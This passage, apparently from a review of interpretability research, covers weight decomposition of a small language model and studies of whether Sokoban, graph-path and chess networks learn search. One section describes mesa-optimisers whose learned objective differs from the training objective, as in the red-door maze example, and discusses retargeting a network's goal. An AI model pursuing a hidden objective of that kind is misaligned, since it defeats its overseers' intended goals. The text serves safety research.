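Bushnaq and colleagues trained the language model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, on the Pile, a large collection of text. They allowed VPD to use up to 38,912 pieces across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. It used about 10,000, with an average of 205 active at each position. The second layer had only 848 pieces in use, compared with 3,709 in the first and 3,472 in the last.

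The researchers trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs with each method's reconstruction. With the usual training methods, VPD damaged the model's predictions less than the transcoders did at a given level of sparsity. This held whether they measured sparsity by active pieces per matrix, active pieces per MLP or total active parameters. A language model rated VPD's pieces and the transcoders' units about equally coherent, as long as pieces with very low importance were excluded.

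The comparison favoured VPD, because its training rewards accurate final predictions while transcoders usually learn to imitate each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on final predictions too, VPD lost its clear advantage. The best transcoders raised the model's loss by only 0.18 when every replaced layer received the original activations, compared with about 0.3 to 0.4 for VPD. But those same transcoders raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received the slightly wrong output of the ones before it, while VPD's result stayed about the same. The transcoders had apparently adapted to their training conditions instead of learning what each layer does.

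The evidence against splitting is stronger. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, twice and four times the original number of available pieces. Each time, it used between 6,500 and 7,000, counting a piece as used if it was active at least once per million tokens. The number of transcoder latents in use, however, grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. This suggests that the model's weights limit how many pieces VPD finds, as one would hope for a basic unit.

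The number of pieces is steady, but the pieces themselves only partly match between runs. The researchers repeated VPD with different random seeds and matched each piece with its most similar counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that pieces write to and 0.52 for the directions they read from, compared with about 0.13 before training. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, although those trained on final predictions scored only 0.44. Low agreement also makes another result on splitting less convincing. Only 2.7 percent of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57 percent for per-layer transcoders, but a piece with no close match would also count as unsplit.

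Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of a single correct one. If they are right, we shouldn't require basic units to form the same list twice, and we should rely more on the tests of removal.

### One attention behaviour in several heads

The name-completion circuit treated attention heads as its parts. VPD does not assume that heads are parts, because a piece of a query or key matrix can cover every head in its layer. An attention score comes from multiplying queries by keys, so it is a sum over pairs of pieces. For the activation $h_t$ at the current position and $h_{t'}$ at an earlier one, the score in one head is, up to scaling,

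$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (V_c \cdot h_t)\,\big(U_c \cdot R\,U_{c'}\big)\,(V_{c'} \cdot h_{t'})$$

where $c$ runs over the query pieces, $c'$ over the key pieces, and $R$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. Researchers can therefore see how much of the attention comes from each pair.

One head in the model's second layer looks like a typical previous-token head, with about 60 percent of its attention going to the token just before. But a single pair of pieces produces attention to recent tokens in several of that layer's heads, and both pieces matter at more than 96 percent of positions. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally had a lot of it, while removing other query pieces made no noticeable difference.

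The same query piece also combines with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and some connecting words. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, and how far back depends on the head. As a basic unit, a head is therefore too fine to capture a whole behaviour, which uses several heads, and too coarse to isolate one, because the same head takes part in several.

Another query piece in the layer is less spread out. It responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and lies mainly in one head, with some of its weight in a second. It is active on most such verbs but usually matters only when a word like "it" or "there" comes before them, because a query piece affects attention only if a matching key piece is active earlier in the text. A piece's activation can therefore differ from its causal importance.

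### Six pieces or 150

For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the pieces the model uses for this one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and computed new importance values, making as few pieces important as possible while keeping "her" likely.

When they removed everything unimportant, six pieces were enough to predict "her", and these pieces formed two pathways. One carries information about being female from "princess" to the next position through attention in the last layer. The other detects the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that could follow it. This looks like a good explanation, and the six pieces also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

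But the six pieces gave "her" a probability of 0.895, much higher than the full model did. When an adversary chose how much of the other pieces to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005. The other pieces clearly matter, because some support competing predictions and others limit those predictions.

With the adversary included in the search, the circuit had 150 pieces. Its probability for "her" under adversarial masks was 0.443, much better but still below the original. The circuit for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 pieces, 95 of which also appeared in the princess circuit at the same positions. The six-piece version of the prince circuit predicted "his" even for the princess sentence, which suggests that the model may use male pronouns by default.

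The small circuit is still useful for some purposes. One of its six pieces carries the information about being female into the output, and removing it alone from the full model changes the top prediction from "her" to "his". But the circuit lists the strongest positive contributions and does not explain how the model arrives at 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues think many earlier circuit studies have the same problem, because the circuits were tested by switching off everything else in one fixed way. Wang and colleagues had already found something similar when they tested the name-completion circuit for completeness. However, Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all 150 pieces of the more faithful circuit, so it does not yet provide a fuller explanation.

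### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece is a separate part of the algorithm, a person should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues found at least six pieces in the third layer's MLP that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but not on ordinary colons. In one of these pieces, they kept the direction it reads from and replaced the direction it writes to with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces.

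The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights. LoRA trained on ten examples caused fewer side effects than the hand edit in the surrounding text, but more across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, it caused fewer in both. The researchers had chosen emoticons because the model had pieces devoted to them, so a typical behaviour would probably be harder to edit. Still, the hand edit needed no further training, and the researchers knew in advance what it should do.

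### How much of the model the pieces recover

A model can lose a lot of ability while its loss hardly changes. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also report *pretraining compute recovered*. If this is 10 percent, the reconstruction predicts text only as well as the original model did when it was 10 percent of the way through training. These results leave out $\Delta$:

| Mask | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
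|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Random masks do better than the rows below them because they leave the supposedly unimportant pieces partly on. With an average of 205 pieces per position, the model is about as good as the original was after 12 percent of its training, so the pieces marked as important do not account for much of what the model learned later. This is still not bad by the standards of the field. When an earlier SAE with 16 million latents replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the equivalent figure was 10 percent, although the two models are too different for a close comparison.

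The decomposition also fails the test of removal in any combination if the adversary has enough time. The difference between the original predictions and those under adversarial masks was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that guessed evenly among all 50,277 tokens would differ from the original by at most 10.8. So removing some combinations of "unimportant" pieces moves the predictions much further from the original than random guessing would.

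Nobody knows how robust a good decomposition should be, so it is hard to say how bad this is. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness by the removals that people might actually make. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology is unlikely to find by chance a combination that takes hundreds of steps of deliberate search to find. This standard seems reasonable for editing, but a claim to have found the model's true parts should have to pass a stronger test. The researchers also expect that better training could make the decomposition much more robust.

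### From pieces to whole mechanisms

Even a perfect set of rank-one pieces would probably not be a set of basic units, because some pieces have more than one function. Bushnaq and colleagues added the penalty on frequent use partly because they had seen signs of pieces contributing to two unrelated computations, one when the activation pointed along the piece's reading direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Even with the penalty, one piece in the princess circuit seems to have several functions, since it responds to women's names but also to various other contexts, some of them scientific.

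Other pieces are too small, because each belongs to a single matrix and a mechanism can involve several. The mechanism for opening angle brackets seems to include pieces from the value matrices of two layers. A mechanism for adding days of the week might rotate a plane, which takes at least two rank-one pieces even within one matrix, and many different pairs would work equally well. The researchers therefore group pieces that tend to matter at the same time into larger components. Their method only groups pieces that matter at the same position, so it could miss the connection between the query and key pieces of an induction head, which act at different positions.

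Grouping after training also makes the earlier test stricter than necessary. If two pieces belong to one mechanism, the adversary should have to remove them together. VPD lets the adversary remove only one, so the test may count a good decomposition as faulty.

### Which description should be short

An SAE is optimized for a short description of a network's activations, while APD and VPD are optimized for a short description of the mechanisms the network uses on each input. In VPD, these are the pieces of the weights that matter for that input. Braun and colleagues can therefore define a feature in a new way, as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Under this definition, "cat or car" would be a feature only if the network had a mechanism devoted to that combination. In the thought experiment about a thousand animals in fifty dimensions, the animals and their attributes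 could both be features, because different circuits use them.

A few weights can still perform a complicated computation. Suppose one piece adds 1 to a neuron's input, another subtracts 1, and the neuron sets negative values to zero. The first piece alone gives an output of 1, the second alone gives 0, and both together give 0, so the effect of the first depends on whether the second is active. When hundreds of pieces affect the same neurons, listing them explains little. Early measurements suggest that the interactions in this model are simpler than they could have been. However, the circuit diagrams by Bushnaq and colleagues show only how strongly one piece influences another on a given input, so they cannot be run in place of the model. The researchers say they lack a general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

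Their method for grouping pieces shows how much depends on the choice of description. Suppose there are $k$ components, component $i$ matters at $s_i$ positions, and it contains $r_i$ rank-one pieces. The method minimises

$$\sum_i s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i)$$

The $\log_2 k$ is the cost of naming a component from a list that the reader already has. The $\alpha r_i$ is the cost of describing its contents to someone who is looking at only one input and has no list. If two pieces matter equally often, and a fraction $q$ of the positions where one matters are also positions where the other does, merging them shortens the description when

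$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

With 10,000 components and two pieces that coincide half the time, the limit is about 6.6. A researcher who mainly wants a short list that works across the whole dataset might set $\alpha$ to 5, and should then treat the pair as one unit. Setting $\alpha$ to 10 puts more weight on keeping the explanation of each input small, and the same two pieces should then stay separate. If they coincide 90 percent of the time, the limit rises to about 60, so the choice of $\alpha$ matters much less for pieces that almost always work together. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they did most of their analysis on the separate pieces.

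## Sokoban and graph paths: what counts as search inside a network

The mechanisms in the earlier cases did small jobs, such as choosing a pronoun or copying a name. Some networks seem to do a larger job, working out possible courses of action and choosing a good one. This search might be a basic part of the network, an arrangement of smaller parts, or just a convenient description of the whole. Which it is depends partly on what "search" means, and researchers disagree about that.

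### From optimisers to plans

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the search for a way to do this was done by the cap's designer and not by the cap.

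Training is also an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*, which can differ from the objective used in training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it entered a maze with blue doors. If it had learned to look for red things, it could then navigate skilfully to something other than a door. This is why AI safety researchers want to know whether networks search, but Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to pursue a coherent goal.

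*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes plans from search. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan if a simple model can read the plan from the network's activations and editing those activations changes the plan to match. To search, the network must also generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value. A network that only recalled a familiar route would have a plan but would not be searching.

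Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use an intermediate definition: an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influence its actions. An agent that kept repairing a single plan could meet this definition without comparing two plans.

### Search without a list of candidates

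The essay *Searching for Search* treats search more broadly, as shrinking a large space of possible solutions to one. If there are $2^N$ possibilities, this takes $N$ bits of optimisation, and one can ask where those bits come from.

A planner can narrow its options through the concepts it uses, as well as by comparing candidate plans. Chess masters remember positions by treating common groups of pieces as single units, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Their concepts leave out most possible arrangements, so there is less to search through. For example, a five-step plan with eight options at each step has 32,768 versions, so picking one takes 15 bits. If good concepts leave two sensible options per step, only 32 versions remain, and picking one takes 5 bits. The concepts have supplied the other 10 bits, two thirds of the total, before the planner compares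 any plans.

A search can also look for constraints. Someone planning a long trip can work out that they need a flight, and therefore a way to the airport, almost regardless of the destination. Similarly, a serious threat in chess restricts every good plan. A network that searched over constraints might never represent a complete candidate plan, so a test for such plans would miss the search.

The essay also predicts that a general search procedure will accept new targets, as a route planner accepts any address. The target would then be an input to the procedure instead of being built into it. If researchers could find that input in a network, they might be able to read the network's goal and even replace it, which is called *retargeting* the search.

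This broad view makes it hard to say what isn't search. An image classifier also reduces an enormous number of possibilities to one label, but as the essay acknowledges, most people would not call that search.

Some researchers have concluded that search is too unclear a category to be worth pursuing. One could describe a thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down", even though it follows a fixed rule. Conversely, a network with a limited number of steps has to approximate an open-ended search with a collection of heuristics, or simple rules. A definition wide enough to cover trial and error, gradient descent and binary search amounts to little more than "start with some options, keep changing them, and end with one action", which doesn't help researchers decide what to look for in the weights. A narrow definition is easier to test, but it may not match what the network does.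 Even if researchers found search, it might not reveal a goal, since many procedures that fit the wide definition have no consistent objective.

The suggested alternative is to look for smaller steps, such as generating, scoring or eliminating options. Even these can be ambiguous, because merging two options is the same as modifying one and deleting the other. Still, the argument is much stronger against asking "does it search?" than against asking about particular properties. The definitions above suggest six that researchers can check separately:

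| Property | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Activations represent possible actions, plans or states, including some that the network later rejects |
| Transitions | The weights encode what can follow what |
| Evaluation | Some quantity tracks how good a candidate is, and changing it changes the result |
| Selection | One candidate replaces the others because of its evaluation |
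| Use of extra time | More steps of computation produce better plans |
| Separate target | One part specifies the goal, and replacing it redirects the same procedure |

### Thinking time in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so one push can make a level unsolvable. The levels used for training had four boxes on a 10 × 10 board, including the outer walls.

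Guez and colleagues introduced the network in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). It is a recurrent network, not a transformer, so it runs the same layers repeatedly and carries its activations forward. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs them three times per move. The layers are mostly convolutional, meaning that the same small grid of weights, called a *kernel*, combines the activations of each square and its neighbours. During training, the network gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for removing a box from a target and 0.1 for every move. The developers did not build in a simulator of the game or a planning procedure.

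Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) gave the network extra computation before its first move by showing it the opening position repeatedly. Six of these extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percent. On the levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early without them. The network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Its plan improves faster than usual during these circles, and six extra steps at the start eliminated about 75 percent of the early circles. The network apparently learned during training to stall until its plan was ready.

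A linear probe could predict at least 90 percent of box movements 50 steps ahead, and editing the activations to change the probe's reading often changed the movements. So the network causally represents a plan. But the researchers concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. They couldn't find a representation of how good each plan was, and thinking time was not more useful on levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions.

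Bush and colleagues studied a similar network at about the same time and were more optimistic. They used probes to read its plans and saw routes growing from the boxes and the targets at once. In one example, a longer route replaced a short one because an obstacle blocked the first. This looked like *bidirectional search*, which works from both ends until the two halves meet, but probes could not show how the weights produced it.

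### How the network builds a route

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the weights of the network from the 2024 study. Each of the network's three layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Of the 96 channels, 59 are *path channels*, which store planned movements. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that the network plans to push a box right from there, and a trail of such squares forms a route. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, while others hold moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions.

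It builds a route like this:

1. **Starting.** The first weights to process the picture detect boxes and targets. They activate a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading towards each target.
2. **Extending.** *Plan extension kernels* lengthen these trails by one square at a time. If "box right" is active at a square, a forward kernel activates it one square further right, and a backward kernel activates it one square further left. Other kernels add turns, but their weights are smaller, so a trail usually goes straight until something stops it.
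3. **Pruning.** Walls put negative values into the path channels. The extension kernels spread these values back along the trail just as they spread positive ones, which weakens the trail and lets another branch grow.
4. **Selecting.** If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other. Suppose "down" has a value of 0.52 and "right" has 0.48, and every update doubles the gap. After five updates the gap would be 1.28, so a small initial advantage is enough to settle the choice.

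One 20 × 20 level shows the pruning. A trail growing back from the target went straight up, hit a wall, turned and hit another wall. Negative values then spread back to the earlier junction, where a branch grew in a different direction until it met the trail from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route through that wall.

They repeated this intervention on 512 levels, in cases where a negative value seemed to be weakening a neighbouring square. Making the value positive prevented the weakening 85.1 percent of the time in the long-term channels, but only 48.9 percent in the short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as selecting between directions and preventing moves that would trap a box.

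Other tests support the rest of the account. Erasing the information the path channels stored from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing it from the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5 percent, while erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent. Editing the box channels could redirect the network's next move 86.3 percent of the time. Editing the player's channels could do so only 53.2 percent of the time, partly because they have no effect while the player is pushing a box. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between "down" and "right" left both routes active.

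Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most had the same pattern of mutual suppression. But the explanation is incomplete, because the researchers could not label 21 of the channels and don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen route for no apparent reason.

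### A race between routes

The Sokoban network therefore has candidates, transitions and selection, and it benefits from extra time. It is less clear whether it evaluates its candidates. In ordinary search, a *value function* estimates how good a position or plan is. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a path's activations plays this role, since obstacles lower it and the network selects the stronger path.

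To see what path strength measures, the researchers gave the network two partial routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because its trail arrived with a higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, the network chose the shorter one. Path strength therefore doesn't measure the total number of moves, even though training deducted 0.1 points for every move. The network normally finds short routes anyway, since trails grow one square at a time and a short one tends to connect first.

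This is closer to a race than to an evaluation of finished plans. The network has a separate output that estimates future reward for use in training, but the researchers think it probably just counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate depends on the plan and isn't used to select it. The failure in 2024 to find a value for each plan makes more sense given that the value is spread along the path rather than being a single number for the whole plan.

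Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless present the network as a mesa-optimiser, and say that no agent-like example existed when Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term. The label seems too strong if a mesa-optimiser needs an explicitly represented objective. The abstract of the conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), more cautiously describes the algorithm as "planning-like" and does not mention a value function.

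Retargeting is possible only in a limited sense. The network reads the positions of the targets from the picture, so the same kernels can build routes to different places. But the researchers did not find a part that someone could replace to give the network a different kind of goal, such as keeping boxes away from targets. The goal seems to be built into the weights that start trails at the targets.

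The network's parts also don't correspond neatly to those of a textbook search algorithm. The same extension kernels generate routes, encode the rules of movement and spread the negative values that prune routes, so a researcher could not remove evaluation and leave route generation intact. Channels and kernels carry out the search together, and they are the natural basic units in this network.

### Why large boards defeat it

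The network's final layers accept only boards of the size used in training. For larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a small probe that reads the next move from the activations. The network could then solve some boards with three to four times the area of the training boards. It could also solve zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 × 15, but it failed on those 16 × 16 or larger, however much computing time it had.

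This happens because activations fade as a trail gets longer, and more time does not help if the signal disappears on the way. If each extension kept, say, 90 percent of the previous square's activation, about 35 percent would remain after 10 squares and only 4 percent after 30.

Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25 and another type of level up to 40 × 40. In the illustration, this would raise the 90 percent to 108 percent, so the signal would no longer fade. With a factor of 1.4, the network's plan got stuck in a loop on a 40 × 40 board, and it could no longer backtrack. The repair is good evidence for the researchers' account. It also shows that the network had learned a procedure suited to small boards, whereas a hand-written search algorithm would work on a board of any size given enough time and memory.

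### Finding a path by merging sets

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, studied a simpler task. A small transformer receives a start, a goal and a list of one-way connections between numbered points, or *vertices*. The connections never form a loop. The transformer has to name the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on its training examples. In ordinary random graphs, the model rarely has to look more than a step or two ahead to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. A model trained on these graphs was 93 percent accurate when it had to look four steps ahead, but 26 percent accurate at five. The researchers then designed examples that required different amounts of look-ahead equally often and gave no useful shortcuts. A six-layer model trained on these examples scored at least 96 percent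 on every type of graph they tested, with up to 41 vertices and 20 steps of look-ahead.

They found that this model works on all vertices at once. For each vertex, it stores a set of other vertices that can be reached from there. At each layer, attention finds a vertex at the edge of this set and adds that vertex's own set. The researchers call this *path merging*. (The model can also work backwards, storing the vertices from which a given vertex can be reached.)

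Take a path of eight vertices, A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H. The first layer reads the connections, and each later layer merges the largest sets available:

| After layer | Set stored at A | Set stored at C | Set stored at E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | C, D | E, F |
| 2 | A to C | C to E | E to G |
| 3 | A to E | C to G | E to H |
| 4 | A to H | C to H | E to H |

In the third layer, A's set ends at C, so A adds C's set to its own and reaches E. In the fourth, it adds E's set and reaches H. The distance covered doubles from 1 to 2 to 4, and would reach 8 if the path were longer. Following the path one connection at a time would take seven steps. If A also had a connection to a dead end, the model could choose B over the dead end because only B's set contains H.

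Saparov and colleagues tested this account by changing the inputs to individual attention operations and rebuilding the chain of operations that led to each answer. They found a complete chain of merges in 92 to 99 percent of the examples, compared with at most 5 percent for an untrained model. Their analysis discards operations that don't fit the account, so the model may also be using other methods. Only about 69 to 86 percent of its merges used the largest sets available, but the model had more layers than it needed, so training did not favor efficiency.

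### Larger graphs and larger models

As the researchers increased the maximum graph size towards 50 vertices, fewer training runs succeeded, until almost none did. Larger models did not help. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, the amount of training needed to learn the task had no clear relation to model size, across models with between 0.9 million and 60 million parameters.

The difficulty seems to be in learning the procedure, even when the model has enough layers to carry it out. When the researchers varied the size of the graphs, these models had eight layers, which is enough to cover 128 steps by the doubling rule, so a lack of layers can't be the whole explanation.

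Later work suggests that the type of graph matters. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers were trained to determine whether two vertices were connected. Larger models learned this more easily on grids, especially those with few dimensions, but had trouble with graphs made of many separate chains. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), Ye, Fu and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can handle graphs whose vertices are up to $3^L$ steps apart. The model learns the general procedure if most training graphs are within this limit, but graphs beyond it push the model towards a heuristic based on how many connections each vertex has. Restricting the training graphs also helped ordinary transformers, so a failure to learn search may result from the training data rather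 than a permanent limit of the design.

### Is path merging search?

Path merging generates a huge number of possibilities but never ranks them, since a vertex is either in a set or not. The 2024 definition of search requires evaluating possibilities and selecting among them by value, so path merging qualifies only if reaching the goal counts as a value of 1 and not reaching it counts as 0.

The transformer's procedure can plausibly be called search, since breadth-first search also expands outwards and checks whether it has found the goal. The transformer also has a clearer target than the Sokoban network. Its goal is a vertex named in the input, and changing that vertex leads the same procedure to a different answer.

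However, the sets don't depend on the goal, so the model could compute nearly all of them before the goal is given. *Searching for Search* predicts that a general search will depend heavily on its target, but path merging depends on the target only when selecting the answer. One could equally describe the procedure as building a table of connections and looking up an entry, since repeatedly multiplying a matrix of connections by itself produces the same table.

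The task cannot settle the matter, because Saparov and colleagues accepted any vertex on any path to the goal. A model therefore had no reason to compare successful paths. If connections had different lengths and only the shortest path counted, a successful model would have to keep track of how long each path was. For now, path merging can reasonably be called search in the sense that breadth-first search is. But it is weak evidence that transformers learn the kind of search that worries Hubinger and colleagues, in which a network scores its options against its own objective.

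### What running the same layers again allows

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer has its own weights. If a search needs to evaluate options at ten stages, training has to produce an evaluator in ten places. *Searching for Search* gives this as a reason to doubt that transformers learn search of the usual kind. A fixed stack can still look some distance ahead, as the graph models do and as some evidence from chess networks suggests, but the number of layers sets a fixed limit on that distance.

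The Sokoban network has to learn its extension kernels only once per layer, because it reuses them at every square and on every pass. It runs nine layers of computation for each move, and six thinking steps add another 54. It also keeps its unfinished plan from one step to the next.

A transformer can get something similar by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. Depth-first search follows one branch until it fails and then backtracks. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two layers are enough for this search if the model writes out each vertex it visits. With $k \ge 3$ layers, the model can also look ahead by $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps before choosing a branch, which is 9 steps for six layers and 33 for eight. They also proved that a two-layer model can learn this search from suitable training data and apply it to new graphs. In practice,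 Saparov and colleagues found that writing out the search reduced the number of layers needed, but their models still did worse as graphs grew.

Another option is to run one transformer layer repeatedly. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified layer to identify which vertices were connected, using three loops and paths of four vertices. When run for six loops, it gave perfect answers for paths of 16 vertices. It missed connections when run for fewer loops and reported nonexistent ones when run for more.

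Their analysis explains why. Let $P$ be a matrix that spreads information from each vertex to its neighbours, and let $E$ be a matrix in which every pair of vertices has the same value. After $t$ loops, the layer's output is

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\,\big(P^{3^t} - E\big)$$

Each loop triples the number of spreading steps, from 27 after three loops to 729 after six. Many steps are necessary because each one passes on only part of the information. The network learns $\gamma$ during training, and it is usually slightly below 1. If it were 0.999, the factor in front of the brackets would be 0.99 after three loops, 0.69 after six and 0.04 after eight. By then the output would be almost equal to $E$, and every vertex would seem connected to every other. An error too small to matter during training grows with each loop until it ruins the answer. Training with more loops brings $\gamma$ closer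 to 1 and widens the range in which extra loops help. The Sokoban network has a milder version of this problem, as its success rate falls slightly after more than 16 thinking steps.

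## Leela chess: look-ahead or recognised patterns

In an artificial graph, a network has little to do except find paths. In chess, it can choose a good move either by working out what will happen next or by recognising a familiar kind of position, so its method is harder to identify. Researchers have been studying the internals of Leela, a chess-playing transformer, since 2024, and they still disagree about which of these it does.

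The transformer is part of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. In the full engine, the network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a separate algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations. Interpretability researchers study the network without the search. Its *policy* output assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass, without being run on the positions that follow. The network alone still has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

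The network learned its policy by imitating the results of tree search. It could do this by doing some search of its own, or by learning which moves tree search tends to select in which positions.

### The square where the rook will land

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of Leela with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens, and its score for a move depends only on the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that it might also store information about future moves on the squares involved in those moves.

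In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. If it does, White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of that third move.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve those. They also discarded the puzzles that Leela got wrong, because it would be unclear which future moves to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 percent of these, compared with 47 percent of the original set, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker on the other 17 percent.

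For activation patching, the researchers slightly altered a copy of each board, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that greatly changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activation of one square in one layer from Leela's run on the altered board into its run on the original, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

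In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50 percent down to 13 percent. The squares involved in the first move and in the alteration were bound to matter at some point, so the comparison is with the other 61 squares. Patching the most important of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50 percent down to about 37 percent.

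One attention head in layer 12, called L12H12, often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square (from h4 to g6 in the example). The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight linking those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 weights to zero.

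Other heads attend to the squares that a particular piece could reach. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from moving information out of the square where the rook landed, except back to the square it came from. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. These heads therefore seem to help work out what a piece could do after a future move.

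Finally, the researchers trained a probe to name the third move's landing square. Given the first move's landing square $t_1$, the probe scores each square $y$ by comparing the two activations:

$$P(y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1}\big)$$

where $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. It was right 92 percent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

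This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead, meaning that it uses representations of future moves to choose the present one, but not that it searches, which would also require comparing alternatives. Jenner draws this distinction in an essay about the project, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. For example, a network could look ahead without searching if it followed only one promising line and fell back on a safe move when that line turned out badly. Jenner suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines, but doubts that it has a separate goal that someone could replace.

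### The same evidence as a pattern

The opposing view is that Leela recognises *multi-move patterns*. It might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook is ready to move to the h-file. With more training, it would learn that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

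A network that relied on recognised patterns would still need to represent whether the rook can safely reach h4. Patching h4 would remove that information, and a probe might find it there. Any method that only shows that the information is present and matters will therefore give similar results whether the network looks ahead or recognises patterns. The two kinds of network get the information differently, which matters when a combination is unfamiliar. One that steps through the moves could find the bishop's defence without similar examples in training, while one that relies on patterns would need them.

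One sceptic of learned search tested Leela on composed chess problems, which people design to be surprising and differ from positions in ordinary games. Filtering a large collection left 1,895 problems in which White had exactly one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in a little over half.

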